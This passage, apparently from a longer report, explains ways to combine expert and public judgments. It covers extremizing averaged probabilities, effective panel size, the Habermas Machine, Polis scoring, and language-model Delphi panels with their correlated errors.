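The comparison left out the median of the experts' medians, which also resists outliers. In the engineers' example it gives 80 homes, close to the 91 from the combined distribution. An analyst who needs only a point estimate may therefore lose little by using this median, although these results can't confirm that. The analyst would still need the experts' other quantiles to give a range or to score anyone's calibration.

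### Extremizing averaged probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, each person gives just one probability. Suppose five people each put the chance that a gate will stick this winter at 70%. If all five relied on the same inspection report, they have one piece of evidence between them and the combined answer should stay at 70%. But suppose the chance was 50% before anyone looked, and each person then found independent evidence. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the even starting odds by 7/3. Together they give

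(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69

or odds of 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%.

Extremizing allows for this by pushing an averaged probability away from 50%. One version takes the geometric mean of everyone's odds and raises it to a power *a*. In this example, *a* = 1 leaves the answer at 70%, *a* = 2 gives 84% and *a* = 5 gives 98.6%.

No one can tell from the answers alone which power is right. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody flips a coin drawn from the basket and gets heads. Two forecasters who see that flip should each put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, and so should anyone who combines their answers. If they had seen separate flips of the same coin, both heads, each would still say 2/3, but the right combined answer would be 4/5.

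Errors near the ends of the scale are another reason to extremize. A person whose evidence supports 95% can overshoot by at most 5 points but undershoot by far more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that this pull doesn't affect the median.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes a more precise rule: push the combined estimate away from the prior, the probability before anyone considered the new evidence. Pushing away from 50% is wrong when the prior is different. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious flood is normally 1%, and two hydrologists with independent evidence each raise it to 5%. Their combined estimate should be about 22%, because each has found a separate reason for more concern. Squaring their odds, as if the prior were 50%, would lower the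 estimate to 0.3%.

Extremizing has brought modest gains in forecasting tournaments. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested a formula based on shared information on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered for the Good Judgment Project. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, the plain average scored 0.132 and their formula scored 0.123, an improvement of about 7%. They note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and share what they know.

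*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analysed all four years of the tournament. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved their expected Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling random errors, but worsened it by about 0.02 by pulling forecasts towards 50% and losing some of the information that people held separately. A Bayesian formula that extremizes more for larger crowds was the most accurate of the statistical rules overall. However, it did worse than a simpler average when nearly everyone in the crowd came from the same team, because it treated some of their random disagreement as separate evidence.

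These results support extremizing when people make their estimates independently, but suggest caution after a Delphi or a discussion, when everyone has seen the same summary. The power used to extremize is also one more number the analyst can adjust, an objection that *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises. Before using it, an operator should set the power on past questions with known answers and test it on a separate set of them. If there are no such questions, the operator should leave the average unchanged.

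Even without extremizing, averaging odds and averaging probabilities can lead to different decisions about rare events. If one expert gives a 1% chance of a flood and another gives 10%, the geometric mean of their odds implies about 3.2%, while the average of their probabilities is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities when nobody knows which expert to trust. If the flood would cost £2 billion, the expected damage is £64 million using the odds and £110 million using the probabilities. A city planning for the flood should therefore choose its method before it sees the experts' answers.

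### The effective number of independent judges

Experts who share evidence also tend to share mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. The earlier formula for panel size can be rewritten to give the error variance of the mean of *n* answers as σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, where σ² is the variance of each person's errors and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. For *m* people with independent errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

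**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

If panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is equivalent to about 2 independent people. A panel of 1,000 is also equivalent to about 2, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 100 is equivalent to about 9 independent people. The same calculation applies to panels of language models if their errors are correlated.

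An analyst can estimate *r* by comparing panel members' errors on the same calibration questions, though ten questions give only a rough estimate. The formula also does not account for a bias that the whole panel shares on every question, such as a habit of guessing too low, and adding people would not reduce that bias.

A similar expression helps set the amount of extremizing. In the model by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, *r* becomes the share of evidence that any two forecasters have in common. If each person's evidence is fairly weak, the right power is close to *m*. For five people who share half their evidence, *m* is about 1.7, so if they all say 70%, the combined answer is roughly 80%.

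### Leaving the arithmetic to code

An aggregation system should do these calculations in ordinary code and use a language model, if at all, to explain the result. A current model can average three numbers, but a prompt such as "summarise the engineers' estimates" doesn't specify a rule, so 80, 91, 124 and 180 would all be defensible answers. If the model wrote that the engineers expect "around 100" homes to flood, a reader couldn't tell how it had reached that figure or how much weight it had given Costa's estimate.

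Experiments described earlier give some reason to expect that a model would treat a panel's estimates unevenly when pooling them. Models anchored on numbers in their prompts and summarised some people's comments more faithfully than others'. Those experiments did not test pooling, so an operator who wanted a model to do it would have to test it. A simple test would give the model the same estimates several times, in different orders and with different names attached, and compare its answers with the code's output.

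Code applies the same rule every time, and anyone who has the panel's answers can rerun it with other weights or another rule. The model can then describe the finished figures, for example by writing that the combined estimate is 91 homes with a 90% range of 42 to 811, and that two engineers expect fewer than 100 while one expects 400. A short program can check that every number in the description matches the code's output. Phrases such as "most engineers" or "a slight risk" need either a fixed definition or a person to check them.

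## Turning written opinions into a group statement or report

A group statement is a text written to express what a set of people jointly hold. No formula can average written opinions the way code can average three engineers' estimates. Suppose one resident writes that the barrier will save lives, another that it will ruin the harbour, and a third that waterfront owners should pay for it. Somebody has to decide which points to include, how prominent to make each one, and whether to mention that the residents disagree. Readers can't see these decisions in the finished statement, even though it depends on them.

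### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write such statements and tested it on several thousand people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how groups of about five people used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

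1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging by that person's opinion.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants read these statements and rank them, and their real votes choose one.
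6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time so that near-copies don't split the vote. Suppose three of five residents like three almost identical drafts supporting the barrier, but each ranks a different one first. The other two residents prefer a draft opposing it. If only first choices counted, the opposing draft would win with two votes, even though the other three residents prefer any of the supporting drafts. Under the Schulze method, one of the supporting drafts wins.

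The method can also reject a compromise that everyone could accept. Suppose the two drafts are "build the barrier" and "build it if waterfront owners pay half". Three residents slightly prefer the first but could accept either, while the other two could accept the second but strongly object to the first. The first draft wins by three votes to two because rankings record the order of people's preferences but not their strength.

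The 2022 version of the system used predicted strength of agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons for preferring rankings. Nobody knows how to compare the strength of one person's feelings with another's, and people who understood the older rule could have gained influence by exaggerating. In the current version, the two residents who object have to rely on their critiques to change the draft.

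### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, with 439 participants. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator after some training and was promised a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

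The machine had a modest lead over human mediators who weren't professionals, and neither the mediators nor the machine could revise a statement after hearing critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105. Participants tended to like longer statements, but the difference in endorsement remained after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

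A group of 155 people who had not taken part rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", which seems to refer to another rating, in which they were judged less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

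The evidence that critiques help is stronger. In three further samples, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put work into it. To check, Tessler and colleagues had 245 other people write critiques and then rank revised statements, some from a version of the machine that was given the critiques and some from a version that wasn't. The groups preferred the statements from the version given their critiques.

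### Changes in participants' views

Participants' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their scores did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to produce the convergence. The control participants wrote no critiques either, so this comparison alone can't show that the group statement was responsible. But the human-mediator experiment also had no critiques, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence there on the questions where the mediator's statement beat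 the machine's. This suggests that a good joint statement may bring people together whether a person or a machine writes it.

A question like the voting age has no right answer, so nobody can check whether these participants moved towards one. They could have learned from the statement or just followed what looked like the group's view. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. People who saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further towards it, and Tessler and colleagues infer that people were persuaded by the content rather than by exposure alone. That is weak evidence against herding, since people may learn where the group stands from a single statement. A better test would be to show some groups a statement that had nothing to do with their opinions, much as Nelson gave his officers invented statistics.

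In an online citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

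### How much weight minorities received

To see whether the statements favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns texts into numbers and placed each text on a line between agreement and disagreement. On a scale where the majority's average opinion is 0 and the minority's is 100, the first statements scored about 29, and minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The revised statements scored about 36, so the critiques had moved them towards the minority.

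This is good evidence that the machine didn't just write down the majority's view. But the measure tracks which way a text leans and doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. A statement could reach 36 by including the minority's best argument or by describing the majority's position more vaguely. The outside raters, who could have noticed the difference, did not find that the machine included minority views more often than the human mediators did.

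The predicted rankings could also treat people unequally. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Each person would still have one vote in the simulated election, but the software would sometimes cast it for the wrong draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

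### From five people to a thousand

Each statement in the experiments drew on the opinions of at most five people. Tessler and colleagues argue that current models could read thousands of opinions at once, but warn that a model asked to please so many people may produce short, bland statements. Such statements are also hard to check, because no participant can read a thousand opinions to find out whether the model invented one.

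They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

The arrangement might still lose the view of a minority spread across many tables. If 200 of the 1,000 residents are worried about the mudflat and sit two to a table, each table's statement may leave the mudflat out as a minor point. The later stages would then start from 100 statements that don't mention it. If the same 200 people filled 20 tables of their own, the mudflat would appear in 20 statements. An operator could guard against this by passing each table's main objections to the next stage along with its statement.

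In real decisions, people would also have a reason to misrepresent their views. A waterfront owner, for example, might overstate an objection to shift the compromise. Participants in the experiments had nothing to gain by doing this, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict how such tactics would affect the result.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and leaves people too little to do. DeepMind named the machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, citing his view that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks only that people be open to agreement and accepts that they may not reach it. The machine cannot end by reporting that a group's positions are irreconcilable.

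His other main objection is that participants only write and evaluate texts, alone and in private. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it, so he thinks they take no part in the public reasoning that deliberation requires. He also criticises DeepMind for having a model generate the discussion questions and researchers filter them, though he grants that an operator could let the participants choose them.

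The 2026 analysis addresses both points, although Tessler and colleagues first presented it in April 2025, six months before his article appeared. They count a statement of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as common ground, and they want the machine's drafts to start further discussion rather than settle policy. They accept that private mediation gives people less chance to build trust and empathy, but think it may also make it easier for them to say what they really believe.

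Palomo Hernández is right that the voting rule always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the candidates. An operator could partly fix this by always including a draft that sets out the disagreement and by publishing the participants' endorsement ratings, which would be low if the winner was only the least bad option. His criticism that the machine is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, fits the 2022 version better than the current one, which adds up only votes.

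The experiments can't settle the dispute about private participation, because none of them compared the machine with a face-to-face discussion. The evidence on Delphi showed that privacy has clear advantages when the aim is an accurate estimate, but neighbours who will have to live with the barrier may also need to listen to one another.

Equal votes are also a problem because some participants have more to lose than others, as Spang and Coeckelbergh argue in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*. Giving those people more influence would mean deciding how much each person has at stake, and the city should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to the software.

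### Polis and agreement within every group

Polis uses participants' own statements instead of asking a model to write for the group. Participants submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people with similar votes near one another on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into groups. Public bodies in places including Finland, the Netherlands and Taiwan have used it.

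Polis then ranks the statements by how much agreement they have in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until enough people have voted. The software multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's score. The example below has one group of 900 people and one of 100, and it leaves out the added 1 and 2 because they hardly matter in large groups.

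| Statement | Agreement among the 900 | Agreement among the 100 | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| B | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 0.60 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote, with 875 supporters to B's 795. B wins easily on the product because A has so little support in the small group. The formula gives a group of 100 as much influence on the score as a group of 900, which prevents a large majority from deciding the result alone. It also lets a small group block a statement that nearly everyone else supports.

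The score therefore depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had divided the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500, with the opponents of each statement spread evenly, A would have scored 0.77 and B 0.63. Even splitting a group into halves with identical views can change which statement wins. Suppose statement C has 95% agreement in a large group and 60% in a small one, and D has 78% in both. D wins by 0.61 to 0.57. If the software splits the large group this way, C wins by 0.54 to 0.47, because its 95% now counts twice.

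Ranking statements by their lowest level of agreement in any group avoids that last problem, since D's lowest is 78% and C's is 60% no matter how many times the large group splits. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using this rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The rule works best when everyone knows in advance which groups matter. If software finds the groups, a few unusual voters could form their own group and veto any statement.

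### How the organisers shape a Polis result

The number of opinion groups is less certain than reports usually imply. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations on Polis. The software considers only two to five groups and starts each update from the previous grouping, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups matched the reported one in only 70, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Neither number is necessarily right, but if an organiser announces that the public has split into two camps, that number may result as much from the software as from people's opinions.

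Participants also don't see all statements equally often. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe a design in which the software gives priority to statements that are new, help to place people on the map or may build consensus. Gelauff calculated from the code that, after ten votes, a statement everybody supported has 121 times the priority of one everybody rejected, if they are otherwise alike. This helps a good proposal gather votes, but gives unpopular statements fewer chances to find supporters.

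The order of statements matters most when there are too many to read. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available. A software fault made the order random between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations from that period aren't strictly comparable with others.

The organisers influence the result too. They wrote a median of 23 statements per conversation before it opened, and moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, though the rate in a typical conversation was much lower. Some of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off-topic. Anyone who downloads the data can still see how people voted on statements that moderators later removed. They can also regroup the participants or apply another formula, but they couldn't recompute a language model's paragraph this way.

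### Choosing a set of statements

A single statement that has to serve everyone may suit nobody very well. Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which produces a short list of statements instead. Low and colleagues cite it as a theoretical basis for such systems. A language model reads people's written opinions, proposes statements that particular sets of people would like, and predicts how much each person would like each statement. An algorithm then chooses the list and assigns each person to one of the statements on it.

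The method guarantees that a large enough group with something in common cannot be ignored. If 1,000 people are to have five statements, a group of 200 is large enough. If all 200 would rate some statement at least 8 out of 10, the algorithm must assign at least one of them a statement that person rates 8 or higher. The others may still get statements they rate lower.

Whether a group has this protection depends on the length of the list. In the earlier example, the group of 100 would be too small for a list of five statements but large enough for a list of ten. Unlike the Polis score, the guarantee covers every possible group of the required size, so people don't have to be divided into groups beforehand. But it depends on the model's ability to generate the right statement and predict people's ratings. If the model never generates the statement that those 100 people share, the algorithm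 can't choose it.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer the results of social-choice methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis. For the barrier, a list would let the council read the case for protecting the mudflat in its supporters' terms, next to the case for building quickly, though the council would still have to decide between them.

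### What language models lose when they summarise opinions

In the tests described earlier, summaries were less faithful to people who thought most others disagreed with them, and to people who spoke in the middle of a long debate. Those faults affect whose views appear, but a summary that mentions everyone's view can still make the disagreement sound milder than it is.

Low and colleagues measured something close to this on HABERMOLT, the platform where AI agents debate for their users. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement for each of ten debates. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents compared with a plain summary, and rated its specificity from 1 to 5. The table gives results for the platform's own method, in which agents write and rank the statements, and for a single model told to be specific.

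| Method | Judge | Better than the plain summary | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| Agents write and rank | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| One model, told to be specific | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, because naming who should act, and by when, will always put somebody off. The GPT judge's scores support this strongly, but the Claude judge's hardly do, since it rated the specific statement as nearly as representative of the agents as the less specific one. The size of the trade-off remains uncertain because there were only ten debates and no human judges. Both judges rated the statement as much more concrete when the prompt asked for specifics, so whoever writes the prompt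 has a lot of control over how bland the statement is.

Vague wording may not even win people over. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis datasets with their support across opposing groups, and found either no relationship or a negative one. In another test, highly ambiguous statements did not attract people who were initially opposed, and supporters became less enthusiastic about them. These are correlations, so they can't show how clarifying a particular statement would affect its support.

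The two findings are compatible because a statement can be clear without being specific. "Flooding is a serious problem" is clear, but endorsing it commits nobody to anything. "The city should take reasonable steps to protect the waterfront" is ambiguous, since one resident may read it as support for the barrier and another as support for sandbags. Both could endorse it, and the council would not learn which they wanted. An operator can check for this ambiguity by asking a few participants what the statement would require the city to do.

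### Counting themes in a government consultation

The British government's Consult tool takes a more cautious approach by counting themes instead of writing a joint statement. In the benefits consultation, this kept visible the blunt objection that nobody should lose their Personal Independence Payment. A model told to find wording everyone could accept might have written that people wanted better support, which would have been true of many responses but would have hidden the objection.

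A count is also easier to check than a paragraph, because a reviewer can compare each tag with the response it describes. The Incubator for AI's evaluation did this, though with the risk of anchoring described earlier. It tested only the tags, not how well an official or a model turns the counts into a written report. Mahajan's comparison of the Canadian government's six-sentence summaries of its AI consultation with the original responses shows how uneven the coverage can become at that stage.

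Themes can also hide disagreement. Suppose 3,000 residents say that waterfront owners should pay for the barrier and another 3,000 say that all taxpayers should. If an official puts both views under "concerns about funding", the count of 6,000 is correct, but it looks like agreement. The report should split a theme by position when people took opposite sides, and quote a response from each side.

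### The summariser as a facilitator

A model that writes a group statement has much the same power as a Delphi facilitator, since both decide how the group's opinions are presented back to it. The facilitator usually has less freedom. The seven flood experts' median is 4.8 metres whoever calculates it, but two models could write very different accounts of the same seven paragraphs. The Habermas Machine's elections reduce the model's freedom by letting people choose between drafts, though the model still writes every draft they choose from.

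Asking for critiques is a safeguard that an ordinary median doesn't have, but it works best when people are checking for their own opinions. A resident can see that the statement leaves out her worry about the mudflat, but she can't tell whether it leaves out someone else's worry about the cost, because she sees the others' opinions only through the statement. Showing the original opinions next to the statement, without names, would let participants in a small group check it for one another. In a large group, each person could check it against a few opinions chosen at random.

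Even a statement that passes every check shows only what the group finds acceptable. Five residents might all endorse "The barrier will protect the city for a century", although the engineers expect it to last 50 years. Critiques won't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

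Before anyone votes on a draft, the operator should therefore take out the factual claims and send them to the expert panel. The residents' endorsement gives the city the evidence it needs for value judgments, such as "waterfront owners should pay half", but not for factual claims.

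## Using language models in place of human panellists

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi panel takes three to four months, and they note that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. They propose that language models do the work of both the experts and the facilitator.

The panel consists of five copies of one model, each told to answer as a different kind of specialist. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each receives the same evidence and separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A model acting as mediator then summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming the personas or recommending a number. Each persona revises or confirms its estimate, and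 the software combines the results.

These are the steps of a human Delphi, but the five simulated panellists all rely on the same training data. The malware analyst persona has no experience of analysing malware and differs from the others only in the description in its prompt.

### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks, sets of hacking tasks on which other researchers had scored up to 23 AI agents. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores.

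Memory doesn't seem to explain this. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On the third, when the models had to recall the scores without any context, their errors were about three to four times as large.

The panels also responded to evidence. On two of the benchmarks, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92 with full information but −0.22 and −0.40 when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions. Blind guessing would produce a negative correlation, because the average of the remaining scores is slightly lower whenever the hidden score is high. Most of the improvement came from telling the panel which agents it was rating.

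These tests used a single round without a mediator, so they show that the models can estimate well from similar cases but do not show whether feedback helps. Estimating one missing score among 20 is also easier than most expert elicitation. It is more like filling a gap in the harbour gauge's records than predicting the water level in 2056.

The models were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. An operator who needs a range would have to score the models on calibration questions, as with human experts. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better or worse.

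### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one by Murray and colleagues, security experts estimated how likely someone was to develop working malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The 5.0-point difference is less impressive than it seems, because the model panel must have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

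The largest gap was on a level defined by a hacking task called "Unbreakable", where the models' estimates were 51% to 61% and the humans' were 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the time people took to solve this task made it look harder than it was. The models' estimates may have treated that time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

The next study, by Barrett and colleagues, covered ten quantities in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The model panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. The table shows the final medians for attackers with the most capable AI.

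| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The written reasons from both model panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they didn't help explain why one estimate was more than six times the other. Two panels can differ more widely on a count than on a probability, because a probability can't exceed 100% and a count has no such limit.

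The last comparison was with the 2018 ice-sheet study. For strong warming in 2050, both model panels gave medians of about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. By 2300, GPT-5.1 was still near half the human figure, while Opus 4.1 was close to it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that models stay near human experts at short horizons and diverge at long ones. This is true in millimetres, but the gap was already large as a ratio in 2050. The published study may also have been in the models' training data, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence.

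### The ransom question

One of the ransomware questions shows how a simulated panel can go wrong. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The panel had to estimate the average ransom once attackers had help from AI. The study's designers meant the average among victims who paid, but the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. On that second reading, the starting point is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

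The human experts answered the question the designers had in mind. In each model panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000. The table shows their first estimates for the least capable AI, in thousands of dollars.

| Model and wording | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original | 560 | 180 | 180 | 171 | 180 |
| Opus 4.1, original | 575 | 175 | 180 | 170 | 170 |
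| GPT-5.1, clarified | 550 | 575 | 550 | 575 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, clarified | 565 | 575 | 580 | 575 | 560 |

The models' interpretation was defensible, but if the risk model then multiplied their answer by the 30% payment rate, it would put the expected loss from an attack at $49,500 instead of $165,000.

Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. That expert, persona A, was the only one to read the question as intended, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, persona A kept its estimate and suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

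Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. The figure of $165,000 never appeared in the Opus personas' written explanations to the panel, so a facilitator who read only those would have missed the problem. When the researchers stated that the figure applied only to victims who paid, all ten personas' initial estimates were within 6% of $550,000, and most of the gap with the human experts disappeared. Opus 4.1's estimate for the most capable AI still reached 1.7 times the human median, because it predicted that AI would raise ransoms more than the experts did.

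The human answers had shown that something was wrong. Without them, an operator could still have noticed that the first estimates formed two clusters, one about three times as high as the other. In the Opus panel, this warning sign was much harder to see after one round of feedback.

### Why late agreement says little

In the ransomware study, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round, and answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An operator running only one model would see the five specialist personas agree almost perfectly, although switching models would change the answer by almost nine times as much as switching personas.

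The choice of personas matters little for the panel's estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the average changed by only 2 to 3 points. The Opus panel converged more than the human experts did. On one measure, disagreement fell from 0.49 to 0.19 in the Opus panel and from 0.73 to 0.55 among the human experts, while the GPT-5.1 panel started at just 0.10. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, not the final spread within a panel.

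### Shared errors across models

Adding other companies' models helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

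In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the earlier formula makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, assuming the people are interchangeable. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

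A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

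Choosing models from different families is a natural remedy, but accuracy may matter more. If two models each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 14.5%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about 0.1. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly.

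Sometimes every model gets a question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that among 67 models this happened on open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, but hardly ever on multiple-choice questions. Choosing the best of the models' answers can't help when none is right. Questions for expert panels are mostly open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make a mixed panel look safer than it is.

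### What happens when models debate

Many systems have models read one another's answers and then answer again, in the hope that argument will correct their errors. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit comes from having several answers to vote on. A single copy of one small model averaged 72.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks, while five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a plain vote.

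They also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't change the expected accuracy of an agent's belief. For example, each agent might have a bag with six tokens for the right answer and four for wrong ones, and answer by drawing a token. It then sees the answers of five identical agents and adds a matching token for each. On average, three of the five new tokens are right, so the bag has nine right tokens out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular group may become more or less accurate, but the average change is zero.

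The proof assumes that agents only count answers. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat voting under other conditions. In their model, an answer that points strongly to the right idea can improve the next round. The disagreement is therefore over whether models respond to an argument's content or to how many others agree with it. A similar question arises about written reasons in a human Delphi.

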